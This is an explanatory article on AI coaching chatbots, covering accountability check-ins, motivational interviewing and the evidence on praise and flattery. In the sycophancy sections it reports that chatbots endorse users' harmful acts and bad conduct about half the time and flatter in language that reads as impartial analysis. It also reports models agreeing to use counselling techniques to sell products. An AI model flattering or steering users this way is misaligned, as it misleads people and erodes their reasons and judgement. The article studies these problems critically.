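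Two weeks later, 323 people remained in the analysis. On a seven-point scale, average progress was 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. The gap between Leon and no support was a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.33). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who talked to Leon did better than about 63% of those without support. The gap between Leon and the questionnaire was only 0.08 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce.

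Leon made people feel more accountable than the questionnaire (d = 0.43) or no support (d = 0.68) did. All three groups scored similarly on how well their goals matched their own values, which the researchers measured by adding up each person's autonomous reasons for a goal and subtracting the controlled ones.

The paper's title overstates these results. Leon raised felt accountability, and people who felt more accountable reported more progress, so a statistical model finds a path from Leon to progress through accountability. But Leon users made hardly more progress than people who had filled in the questionnaire, which leaves very little overall advantage for that path to explain. Leon did have an advantage over no support, but in that comparison the path through accountability wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also didn't assign people to feel accountable. Someone who takes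 her goals seriously may both feel more answerable and do more, whatever the bot says.

The outcome is also self-reported, and feeling answerable might lead people to claim more progress as well as make more. Of the 84 people who abandoned the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, so those who stayed in that group may have been unusually persistent, which would make the questionnaire look better. About 40% of the goals people set with Leon were unrelated to their careers, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group, so the trial was partly comparing progress on different kinds of goals.

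Check-ins can still work. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné cite a meta-analysis of 138 experiments in which getting people to monitor their progress helped them reach their goals (d = 0.40), with larger effects when they also reported it publicly. It is less clear how much of this effect a chatbot can reproduce. Across the whole trial, felt accountability averaged 3.51 out of 7, below the midpoint of the scale, and had dropped to 3.13 two weeks later.

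### Chatbots compared with human coaches

The best-known claim that a chatbot can match human coaches comes from Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*. They compared two separate ten-month trials with undergraduates at a UK business school. In the first, starting in October 2017, half the students had six monthly sessions with a professional coach. In the second, starting in November 2019, half could use Vici, a chatbot on Telegram. Vici followed a script that helped students set realistic goals and choose actions, then invited them to report progress and change their plans if something was in the way.

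Students rated how far they had achieved two goals and how difficult the goals were, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. By the end, the average score had risen from 27.7 to 41.2 with human coaches and from 26.1 to 41.1 with the chatbot Vici. The paper concludes that the chatbot was as effective as the humans. But students were not randomly assigned to one or the other, so the fair comparison is between each coached group and its own control group. At the seventh survey, students with human coaches were ahead of their control group by 7.8 points, and students with Vici were ahead of theirs by 4.8. Three months later, when the human coaching had stopped but Vici was still available, the leads were 3.4 and 6.1.

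*A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot* (De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, 2026) assigned 114 managers, nearly all from one multinational education company, to a human coach (38), a chatbot (37) or a waiting list (39). The coached managers were to have an hour a week for four weeks, on Zoom with the human or on WhatsApp with the chatbot. Afterwards, managers with a human coach rated their first goal 65% achieved on average, compared with 55% for the chatbot group and 50% for the waiting list. The human coaches' advantage over the waiting list was significant (d = 0.63), but the chatbot's was not (d = 0.20). Results for the second goal were similar, and only the managers with human coaches reported less stress than the waiting list.

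The most obvious reason the second study turned out so differently is that many of the managers hardly used the chatbot. Twelve of the 37 never used it at all, and four of those 12 asked for a human coach instead. Chatbot sessions averaged 18 minutes, not an hour. Only one person in the human group failed to take up the coaching, probably in part because it is harder to ignore a person who is waiting on Zoom. Feeling accountable may therefore matter before any coaching begins, by getting people to turn up.

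The two studies also counted people differently. The 2022 analysis included only students who completed all eight surveys, which was 90% of those with human coaches but 56% of those with Vici. The chatbot may not have caused the dropout, because its control group lost slightly more students and the trial continued into the first months of the pandemic. But if students who benefited little from Vici were more likely to leave, the analysis would overstate its effect. De Haan and colleagues included everyone. When they removed the people who hadn't used their coaching, the chatbot's effect on the first goal rose from 0.20 to 0.42, though with only 25 users left it still wasn't significant.

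The managers were also older and busier than the students, had one month instead of ten, and knew that colleagues were getting a human coach while they got software. Their chatbot was different too, because it used a language model to write questions within a scripted framework. De Haan and colleagues doubt that disappointment at not getting a human coach explains much, and cite an experiment in Barger's *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* (2025). Participants talked either to a human coach or to an animated figure that they believed was an AI but that a professional coach was secretly speaking through. Both groups formed similarly good working relationships with the coach. However, the experiment is evidence about rapport over one hour, not about whether anyone reached a goal or felt passed over for four weeks.

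The 2026 study was not preregistered, meaning the researchers hadn't publicly fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance. This left them more room to choose which results to emphasise, but the human coaches' advantage appears on both goals and would be hard to produce through selective emphasis. The researchers' possible biases could have favoured different results. Terblanche is an AI developer with a commercial interest in the chatbot that did badly. De Haan, who declares no conflict of interest, works at a centre for coaching and was a distant colleague of the participants. He personally chased them until they filled in their questionnaires, and several thanked him for finding them a coach, so some may have wanted to give him good news. Both men also co-wrote the 2022 paper, so the change in results is hard to attribute to who wrote the papers.

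The newer study is better evidence about human and AI coaches, but it doesn't show that chatbots have no effect. De Haan and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of about 0.70. They would have needed roughly 145 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of Leon's. Their main tests also compare each kind of coaching with the waiting list, not with each other. Both chatbots are primitive compared with the models of late 2026, although better conversation wouldn't have helped the twelve managers who never started talking to the chatbot.

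A larger trial in medicine suggests that software may not need to imitate a coach. Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, referred 368 adults at risk of diabetes to either an automated app or a programme led by human coaches. The app used a digital scale, tracking and adaptive notifications, but no conversation. After a year, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the human group had met a combined target for weight, exercise and blood sugar, according to *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either programme achieved. People used the app more steadily but liked it less, and 46.5% of app users would have preferred a human coach (EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*).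 EMJ suggests that future versions add more social accountability. That might please users, but it would also give them a sense of obligation, which the app didn't need to match the results of human coaching.

### Obligation to something that cannot be let down

When an app says it will ask on Sunday about the week's runs, the runner can correctly expect it to ask and to keep her answer. If she runs because she dislikes the thought of recording a third "no", she isn't mistaken about the app, and people have long used diaries in the same way. She is mistaken if she runs because she thinks the coach will be hurt. The scale in the Leon trial can't distinguish between these motives. Participants rated statements such as one about being "held accountable for achieving my goal by the goal-setting system", and a runner with either motive could agree with that.

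Nass's work suggests a third possibility, that the runner knows she is dealing with software and still feels awkward telling it she stayed at home. No false belief is involved, so this isn't deception. It could still be trickery in Noggle's sense, because a developer who cultivates guilt towards something that can't be wronged is encouraging an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. The case changes if the runner asked for the check-in because she knows she hates answering no. She is then using a quirk of her own psychology for her own purposes, like someone who puts the alarm clock across the bedroom.

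A developer could apply the disclosure test directly. Half the users would get an ordinary check-in, and the other half would read: "I'm software, so I won't mind either way. I'll ask on Sunday, and only you will see the answer." None of these trials included such a message. Comparing how many people in each group went running would show how much the check-in's effect depends on the impression that somebody minds.

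Two studies give some reason for optimism. Barger's participants worked well with a coach they believed was a machine, although its skill came from a human. In *GROW* (2026), a study of an AI coach for students, participants liked the coach's reminders and trusted it more when it followed up on earlier goals, and some said they valued it because it didn't judge them. A coach can evidently ask people about their goals without making them feel judged. It can remember that the runner planned three runs, ask about them, and accept the answer without showing disappointment.

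Even an honest check-in might replace her reasons for running with the wish to have something to report. The Leon trial is mildly reassuring, because a shift towards guilt or pressure should have lowered the values score, which did not fall. After two weeks, though, people who felt more accountable tended to give slightly more controlled reasons for their goals (a correlation of −0.15). A link that weak could have many causes, and two weeks is too short to settle the matter. A better trial would stop the check-ins after a few months and track who carried on. The students with human coaches kept their gains for three months after the last session. There is no equivalent figure for Vici, because the students could go on using it.

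A check-in can also be worded as if the user still wants the goal, when the coach ought to ask whether she does. The runner's app let her explain her missed runs with "no time", "tired" or "injured", which all imply that something got in her way, but it had no button for "I've changed my mind". Adding one would take the developer almost no work, and it would let her be accountable for the goal she has now and not just the one she set five weeks ago.

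### When a check-in becomes surveillance

The app already had data from her watch showing that she had missed three runs, but when it asked about them, she could choose how much to explain. She loses some of that choice each time the app gets its answer from a sensor instead. She bought the watch to log her runs, so there is little sinister about that, but it also records her sleep, and she may not have meant her coach to ask about the night before.

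Who can see a user's check-in answers matters more than how often the app asks. De Haan and colleagues let line managers see and rate a participant's goals only with that person's permission, which 81 of the 114 gave. The other 33 may have had various reasons for withholding it, but a company that had switched the feature on for everyone would have overridden them. Asking a runner "How did the week go?" stops being a check-in and becomes surveillance if someone with power over her can read the reply, or if silence counts against her. The risk is greater when an employer has set the goal.

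Developers have a reason to move in that direction, because accountability works when an audience is evaluating the person, and a human audience will probably work better than a simulated one. The runner can get the benefit without the exposure by choosing the audience herself, such as a friend who sees whether she ran but not how she slept.

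## Drawing out a person's own reasons

When the runner starts to doubt whether the race is worth it, her app can remind her that she wanted to feel fit again. It can also ask her why that mattered and let her supply the reasons. Counsellors do this with a method called motivational interviewing, which many AI health coaches copy. *Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rollnick, 2023) defines it as a way of talking with people about change that strengthens "their own motivation and commitment". In the terms of self-determination theory, the counsellor looks for autonomous reasons and tries not to add guilt or pressure.

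The psychologist William Miller first described motivational interviewing in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. It grew out of work with problem drinkers, when many addiction programmes relied on confrontation. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* recounts an early trial in which supervisors ranked nine counsellors by how much empathy they showed. Clients of the more empathic counsellors were drinking much less six months later (a correlation of 0.82). Nine counsellors is a tiny sample, but researchers have since published more than 2,000 controlled trials, according to *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller, 2025). Many of those trials didn't check how well the counsellors used the method, so it isn't always clear what they tested.

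### How the conversation works

The counsellor first builds a working relationship with the client and agrees on a change to discuss. The next stage, evoking, is distinctive. People considering a change usually have reasons for and against it. Counsellors call what a client says in favour of changing "change talk", and what she says in favour of staying as she is "sustain talk". They use open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries to draw out more change talk, and then help the client make a plan.

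Here is an invented conversation between the runner and her app, in which the app speaks first.

| The runner's remark | The app's reply | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| (None yet) | "What made you want to do this race?" | An open question. She can't answer yes or no, and almost any answer will be a reason to run. |
| "I wanted to feel fit again. But I'm shattered, and it's only a race." | "You miss feeling fit." | A reflection. It puts her reason for running a little more strongly and leaves out both reasons against. |
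| "I do. I get out of breath on the stairs at work." | "And you still fitted in 12 runs last month, with the hours you work." | An affirmation. It points to something she really did, which suggests she could do it again. |
| "I suppose so. I slept better on the days I ran." | "What else was different on those days?" | Selective reinforcement. She has offered change talk, so the app asks for more of it. |
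| "I was less snappy. I'd quite like my evenings back, though." | "So you want to feel fit, the stairs bother you, and you sleep better when you run. What would you like to do this week?" | A summary, then a move to planning. It collects her reasons for running and omits her evenings. |

A skilled counsellor would probably have acknowledged that she was tired before returning to her reasons for running. But the selection is part of the method. Miller and Rollnick (2009) write in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* that it has always been about "selectively eliciting and reinforcing" the client's own arguments for change. They expect this to work because people tend to move towards something that matters to them when they argue for it without obvious pressure. Studies of recorded sessions support this. Forsberg and colleagues report that counsellors influence how much change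 talk and sustain talk their clients produce, and that the balance predicts what clients go on to do.

The app's last question may have come too early. Miller and Rollnick describe a drug treatment trial in which counsellors had to follow a manual and end a single session with a plan, whether or not the client was ready. About two-thirds of the clients were ready, and as a group they stayed almost completely off drugs for the next year. The others had become more committed during the session, but their commitment fell back to zero when the planning began. They kept using drugs often, though half as often as before. A counsellor who wasn't tied to the manual would have noticed them backing away and stopped.

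### How well language models do it

Language models can now write good individual replies in this style. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, tested ten models on MITI, a standard scale for rating counsellors. Each model rewrote the counsellor's lines in transcripts of counselling conversations, while the client's words stayed the same. On 96 scripted transcripts, eight of the ten models reached at least a "fair" standard on all four main measures. The best three then rewrote the psychiatrist's lines in 34 real sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and patients at an Indian hospital. On a combined score that penalised long replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in seven.

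The score probably overstates the models' skill. One measure is the share of reflections that are "complex", meaning that they add something to what the client said. It was about 96% for the models and 39% for the psychiatrist, just below the threshold for "fair". But the psychiatrist was talking to a patient in real time, typically in about seven words, while the models' replies had a median length of 27 to 46 words. When one patient described their father drinking straight spirits in the morning, the psychiatrist asked, "No dilution?" The question doesn't count as a reflection, but it kept the patient talking. Jha and colleagues accept that the models' lead may be an artefact of the scale, which gives no credit for even a well-placed "yeah".

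Because the patient's lines were fixed in advance, a clumsy reply also couldn't affect what the patient said next. In an earlier study that Jha and colleagues cite, GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors playing patients and scored only 2.5 and 2.7 out of 5 on the scale's two overall ratings, below "fair" on both. It was an older model with simpler instructions, so the live conversation may not explain the whole gap. The benchmark is good evidence that a model can write a suitable next line, but much weaker evidence that it can conduct a session. It also compares models with one psychiatrist, not with trained therapists in general.

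### Two coaches for physical activity

*GPTCoach* (Jörke, Vainio and colleagues, 2024) tested a coach built on GPT-4 with 16 people, who each talked to it once in a laboratory. The coach used three months of data from their own devices. For each reply, one hidden instruction made the model choose a technique, such as an open question or a reflection, and a second made it write a message using that technique. Trained coders found that only 6.7% of the techniques in its replies went against the method, and most of these were unrequested advice. One experienced coder compared the coach to a counsellor in training. When people gave a reason to change, the coach tended to offer encouragement or advice instead of asking them to say more.

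Without those extra instructions, GPT-4 was much pushier. In a separate test on 160 simulated conversations, it tried to persuade people without asking permission in 43% of its replies, compared with 8% for GPTCoach. It asked a question in only 20% of its replies, compared with 98% for GPTCoach. A developer who simply tells a model to be a motivational coach may therefore get something closer to a lecture. Some participants would have liked a coach that was a bit pushier, including one who wanted a "taskmaster" but admitted that after a missed session "you would want this kindness".

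The same research group then put a version of the coach into an app and tested it for four weeks. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) recruited 54 Apple Watch owners who weren't very active and randomly assigned 26 to the full app, which included a chatbot called Beebo, and 28 to a version with no language model. Both versions had weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as people completed their activities. People without Beebo typed answers to the same questions about their motives but got no reply. The researchers used the watches to measure steps, exercise time, distance and energy burned, and also ran surveys and interviews.

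People with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app but didn't clearly exercise more, which shows that time in the app is a poor substitute for exercise as a measure of success. Across both groups, people walked on average 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study, and the share who got the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week doubled from 36% to 72%. On all four watch measures, the group without Beebo gained slightly more at first and the group with Beebo kept its gains slightly better, but these differences were statistically inconclusive. Jörke and colleagues would have needed hundreds of people to detect a small effect, so the trial doesn't show that the two versions work equally well.

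The way participants talked about exercise changed more. One participant in the Beebo group came to see digging holes in the garden as exercise. Another went from "working out sucks" to looking forward to it. Others said they had become easier on themselves after a bad day. In the surveys, participants' belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points out of 5 with Beebo and 0.8 without. In daily surveys, their view of themselves as active also rose more with Beebo (0.8 points) than without (0.3).

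These are the changes one would hope for from motivational interviewing, and they might help people keep exercising after four weeks. But the evidence for them is thin. The researchers didn't run significance tests on the surveys. The paper's summary mentions greater enjoyment, but the main enjoyment score rose by 0.3 points with Beebo and 0.2 without. Participants in both groups mostly credited the plans, reminders and garden with keeping them going. Beebo also kept to a set sequence of topics, and many people drifted into one-word answers as the questions became repetitive. This is a particular problem for motivational interviewing, which depends on people explaining their own reasons.

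### Steering while seeming to listen

After the invented conversation, the runner might think she had talked the matter through and decided to carry on, even though the app had passed over all three of her reasons for stopping. Black and Forsberg (2020) argue in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* that drawing out only one side can distort a person's decision by playing down good reasons on the other. This would count as manipulation on the account based on worsened reasoning. It could also count as hidden influence, because few people would notice which half of their sentence a coach had repeated.

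Miller and Rollnick say openly that their method steers the client. In this it differs from the client-centred counselling of Carl Rogers, who wanted counsellors not to favour particular kinds of statement. (When one of Rogers' students analysed transcripts of his sessions, he found that Rogers did favour some kinds.) Miller and Rollnick argue that the method can't trick people into doing what they don't want to do. If someone has no motivation of her own for a change, they write, the method "cannot manufacture it". They also say the change must be in the client's interest, "not the interests of another person, service, or organization". They consider it unethical to use the method to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or get people to join a study.

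The first part of this defence is the weaker one. Black and Forsberg doubt that the method works only on people's deeper values, since reinforcing any remark might influence what someone does. Nearly everyone also has some motive for nearly everything. The runner wants both to be fit and to keep her evenings free, so a coach could draw out sincere reasons for either choice. Black and Forsberg also argue that good intentions aren't enough. A cancer doctor might steer a patient towards another round of chemotherapy, sincerely believing it is best, and be wrong. They conclude that counsellors should accept some risk of manipulation and ask whether the benefit justifies it. They think it generally does when counsellors encourage people to take HIV medication.

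The disclosure test gives a less certain answer. The app could say, "I'll mostly pick up on your reasons for running, because hearing yourself say them may help you go." Someone who had asked for help with training might well agree. But Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, says people move towards what they argue for as long as they don't feel coerced or unduly influenced. If the explanation made the runner feel that way, it could weaken the effect.

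### When to stay neutral

Miller thinks counsellors should sometimes avoid steering altogether. He would stay out of a client's decision about whether to have children, but he would steer a man away from injecting heroin mixed with methamphetamine, and a drunk driver away from endangering others. For cases in between, he recommends the "waitress test", which he credits to Terri Moyers. The counsellor asks whether a waitress who spends ten hours a day on her feet, and whose taxes help pay for the counselling, would be happy for the counsellor to have no opinion. The test is rough, and a majority of waitresses could be wrong, but the counsellor has to justify the choice to someone who isn't involved in the counselling.

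Staying neutral takes effort, because a counsellor can favour one side without realising it. Miller recommends going through the pros and cons and giving them equal attention in questions, reflections, affirmations and summaries. The runner's app would then have to ask what else she would do with her evenings, and sound as interested in that as in her reasons for running. But Miller and Rollnick warn that people who are already torn may stay stuck if a counsellor gives both sides equal time, so they don't recommend it when the aim is to help someone change.

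Running in general might pass the waitress test, since exercise is good for nearly everyone. This race is closer to the decision about children, though far less important. The app could reasonably draw out the runner's reasons when she is struggling to do something she still wants to do, and become neutral when she begins to question the goal itself. In the invented conversation, it should have become neutral at "it's only a race".

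### Whether an app meets the conditions

The founders' defence depends on the goal being in the client's interest, on someone choosing deliberately whether to steer, and on a counsellor who notices when the client backs away. An app can meet the first condition when the runner has chosen her own goal and pays for help with it. The developer profits, as a private counsellor does, but the profit needn't determine what she is steered towards. The app would break the founders' rule if it used the same conversation to get her to renew her subscription, as would an employer who used it to get her to want more overtime.

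A developer can't rely on the model to refuse such uses. In *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, Kong and Moon (2025) asked five models to use motivational interviewing to sell things. All five helped with neutral products such as diamonds, usually without a warning, though they mostly refused for alcohol and tobacco. GPT-4o helped despite scoring 95% on a test of knowledge about the method. Diamonds were a pointed choice, because Miller and Rollnick had publicly condemned a diamond company's attempt to hire a motivational interviewer in 2016. The models gave better answers when instructed to consider the method's purpose first. They are now old, and newer models may do better, but the developer still has to decide what the coach is for.

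The deliberate choice is harder for an app, because the developer usually makes it in advance for everyone. The Bloom researchers admitted only people who were at least considering more exercise, so steering them towards it was fairly safe. A commercial app that anyone can download has no such filter unless the developer adds one. Noticing doubt is even harder for a coach that follows a set sequence ending in a plan, like the one in the drug trial's manual. When the Bloom researchers removed the sequence, the conversation became more natural but lost focus.

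A developer could at least instruct the model to watch for doubts about the goal, ask about them, and include them in its summaries. The developer would need to test this separately, because the scale in Jha and colleagues' benchmark gives counsellors higher scores for drawing out change talk. A coach that gave fair weight to the runner's concern about evenings might well score lower.

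## Praise, flattery and false feedback

In the invented conversation, the app reminded the runner that she had fitted in 12 runs last month despite long hours at work. This was praise she could check against her own log. The app could instead have called her an incredible athlete, agreed with everything she said about her week, or made her last run look faster than it was. She might have enjoyed any of these more. Psychologists and sports scientists have tested all three kinds of message, though rarely in coaching itself.

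### Praise that informs and praise that controls

According to Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, praise can add to someone's sense of competence by telling her that she is doing well, and at the same time press her to keep earning approval. The information tends to make people enjoy an activity more, while the pressure makes them enjoy it less. "You kept your heart rate under 140 for the full 20 minutes" mostly gives a runner information. "Good, you did what you were supposed to" tells her almost nothing about her running, but lets her know someone was checking whether she obeyed.

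People hear the same praise differently from different coaches, so its wording alone doesn't determine whether it feels controlling. Deci and Ryan (1987) concluded in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* that positive feedback is neither inherently supportive of autonomy nor inherently controlling. A "well done" from an app that has nagged all week may feel like more pressure.

In 1982, Ryan tested the difference between informative and controlling feedback with 128 students who searched for figures hidden in drawings. Some received informative feedback and others controlling feedback. Ryan then left them alone with more puzzles and some magazines, because people who enjoy a task tend to continue when nobody requires it. Controlling feedback reduced the students' motivation, even when they gave it to themselves. If an app asks runners to score their own sessions, a box labelled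 "I did what I should have done" could therefore put pressure on them, even though they tick it themselves.

On average, though, praise helps. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), by the same three psychologists, pooled 128 studies. Positive feedback made people more likely to continue an activity by choice (d = 0.33) and increased their reported interest in it (d = 0.31). These effects are about as large as Leon's advantage over no support in the career-coaching trial. Rewards given simply for taking part made people less likely to continue by choice (d = −0.40). The analysis covered only activities that people already found at least moderately interesting, so it may not apply to a runner who dreads every session. Praise also tended to help children less than students.

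### Inflated praise and low self-esteem

Adults often give more lavish praise to children who seem to have low self-esteem. In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues asked 712 adults, mostly Dutch parents, what they would say to six imaginary children who had made a drawing, solved a maths problem or played the piano. They counted praise as inflated if it contained a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect". A third of the praise for children with low self-esteem was inflated, compared with 18% for children with high self-esteem (d = 0.46). The researchers then filmed 114 parents giving maths exercises to their own children at home, and again found more inflated praise for children with lower self-esteem.

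To find out what such praise does, the researchers asked 240 children at a science museum in Amsterdam to copy a Van Gogh painting. They then gave each child a note supposedly from a professional painter. Some notes said "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", some left out the word "incredibly", and some didn't mention the drawing's quality. The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of figures, each with an easy figure and a hard one. The researchers told them that they might make many mistakes with the hard figures but would learn a lot.

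After the inflated note, children with lower self-esteem chose fewer hard figures than children with higher self-esteem. After the plain compliment they chose more, and with no compliment self-esteem made no difference. Compared with the plain compliment, adding "incredibly" led children whose self-esteem was at least 1.3 standard deviations below average to choose fewer hard figures, and led those at least half a standard deviation above average to choose more. If scores follow a bell curve, these groups are about one child in ten and roughly three in ten.

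The children with low self-esteem found the inflated note as sincere as the plain one, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by making extravagant praise more convincing. Brummelman and colleagues think "incredibly" sets a standard that an insecure child is afraid of missing next time, though they didn't measure that fear directly. The effect was fairly small, and the slopes for the two kinds of note only just reached statistical significance. The children were 8 to 12 years old and made one set of choices, so the experiment offers only a hint about adults who hear from a coach every day. Still, a coach has little to lose by telling a nervous beginner that she had a good run, without exaggerating.

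What the coach praises may also matter. Brummelman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which praising children for their ability rather than their effort led them to avoid challenges, and praising them for beating others lowered their motivation compared with praising them for mastering a skill. The runner's app has the data to say either "You were faster than most of your group" or "Your last kilometre was as quick as your first", and on this evidence it should use the second.

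### How often chatbots side with the user

Inflated praise exaggerates how well someone did. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user beyond what the facts support, is broader because it also covers the person's opinions and decisions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026), the largest study of sycophancy's effects, examined how chatbots respond when people describe something they did or plan to do.

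The researchers gave 11 models three sets of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for everyday advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers had behaved badly, as decided by forum members. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The researchers then used another language model to classify whether each reply endorsed what the user had done.

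The models sided with the user on 51% of the Reddit posts, although the forum had sided with none of these users, and they endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This must be a gap in percentage points, because the forum's rate was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On the everyday questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so a gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87%.

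That last figure should be read with caution. For the everyday questions and the harmful acts, the researchers counted only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side on about 885 of the 3,027 everyday questions, so most of its replies to them neither endorsed nor criticised the user. The models are also from the generation of GPT-4o, a version of which OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for excessive flattery, and newer models may behave differently. The study's experiments on people are less dated because they concern how people react to agreement, whichever program supplies it.

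### What agreement does to people

In three experiments, 2,405 Americans received replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. Participants in the first two imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. Those in the third discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people whose conduct was endorsed.

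| Experiment | People | Certainty of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but half a point on willingness to apologise is a lot for one short conversation. Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

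People rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, agreement also raised their trust in the chatbot by 6% to 9% and their willingness to return to it by 13%. A developer who compared the two versions by user rating would therefore choose the agreeable one.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition. When they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The experiments therefore compare agreement with disapproval, and part of the difference probably comes from disapproval making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, the researchers also couldn't independently check who had been right. Some participants may have been justified, in which case the agreeable chatbot was accurate, if only by luck. The evidence that agreement misled people is stronger for the imagined disputes, where outside readers had read the same story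 and blamed the person telling it.

In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement influenced them just as much. Labelling a coach as software is therefore not enough to protect people from its flattery. The disclosure was weak, however, because the researchers did not tell participants that the reply had been written to take their side.

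Users may not notice the flattery. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the agreeable and disapproving chatbots as equally objective. The models seldom wrote that someone was "right" and tended to use academic-sounding language instead. When one user admitted to deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model replied that this seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". Someone who wanted reassurance could easily mistake a reply that reads like analysis for an impartial opinion.

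### Why flattery feels like support and fails as coaching

Supportive and flattering coaches both start by taking the person's feelings seriously. If the runner writes that she skipped three sessions because she was worn out, a supportive coach might reply, "That sounds like a hard week. Three missed runs do leave a gap, so shall we look at what's realistic?" A flatterer would write, "Skipping them was exactly the right decision." She may prefer the second reply, and it may even be true, but if the coach would have written it whatever her reasons, she has learned nothing about whether she needed the rest.

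Self-determination theory gives no grounds for treating agreement as support. A coach can respect an athlete's feelings and choices and still tell her that her plan won't work, which she needs to know to choose well.

Flattery also makes praise nearly useless as information. Suppose half of the runner's sessions go well. An honest coach praises 80% of the good ones and, by mistake, 10% of the weak ones. When this coach praises a session, there is an 89% chance that it was good. Suppose instead that a flattering coach praises all the good sessions and 90% of the weak ones. The chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% she would assume without a coach. She will either stop listening or, if she doesn't realise how often the coach praises weak sessions, believe she is fitter than she is.

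Two cycling experiments show how false feedback could hurt performance. *Effects of Deception on Exercise Performance* (Stone, Thomas and colleagues, 2012) describes a study by Mauger and colleagues in which cyclists rode four kilometres on a track. They were faster when they heard accurate comparisons with an earlier ride than when they heard false ones unrelated to how they were doing. Some of the false comparisons were discouraging, so the study is better evidence for accurate feedback in general than against flattery. In an experiment closer to flattery, Micklewright and colleagues showed trained cyclists a speed 5% above their true one during two 20-kilometre rides. On the third ride the display was accurate, and the cyclists set off at a pace they thought they could hold but couldn't. They were significantly slower over much of the last third.

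A workplace coach often lacks information about the other person involved. A manager might use a product like Nadia to prepare for a difficult conversation with an employee, but describe only one side of the dispute. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A manager who gets such a reply will arrive at the meeting more confident but less prepared. The best question a coach could ask beforehand is probably how the employee would describe the dispute.

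Stanford reports that the researchers could make a model more critical by telling it to start its answer with "wait a minute". That may help with the worst cases, but a coach that objects out of habit is no more informative than one that agrees out of habit, because the runner needs feedback that depends on how she is running.

### Lies that make cyclists faster

Some false feedback does improve performance, at least on an exercise bike. In Stone and colleagues' own experiment, nine trained male cyclists rode four kilometres in a laboratory on each of four days. The first ride was for practice and the second set a baseline. On the other two days they raced an on-screen avatar that they believed was repeating their baseline ride. It did so on one day, but on the other the researchers had secretly raised its power by 2%. Roughly half the riders raced the accurate avatar first.

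| Ride | Average time | Effort (scale of 6 to 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, alone | 361.6 seconds | 18.2 |
| Honest avatar | 358.9 seconds | 18.9 |
| False avatar | 355.4 seconds | 19.6 |

The riders were 6.2 seconds faster than baseline with the false avatar and 2.7 seconds faster with an honest one, so the deception accounts for at most 3.5 seconds, about 1% of their time. Stone and colleagues point out that 1% is roughly the gap between gold and silver in elite races of this length. They suggest that cyclists keep some energy in reserve even when they think they are riding flat out, and that the riders used some of it when chasing the false avatar. The extra power came mostly near the finish, from anaerobic energy, which muscles produce without oxygen and which runs out quickly.

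The lie was also very small. Cycling power has to rise by about 2.9% to raise speed by 1%, so the false avatar, with 2% more power, would have finished only about two and a half seconds before the accurate one. Stone and colleagues chose 2% because a rider's power varies by nearly that much from one attempt to the next, which made the trick hard to detect. The riders were therefore chasing a performance they might have managed on a good day.

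A larger lie seems to work less well. In *Increased Fatigue Response to Augmented Deceptive Feedback during Cycling Time Trial*, Ducrocq and colleagues (2017) had eight men and three women ride five kilometres against avatars set at 100%, 102% and 105% of their best previous ride. They finished about 2% faster against the 102% avatar than against the accurate 100% avatar, but no faster against the 105% avatar.

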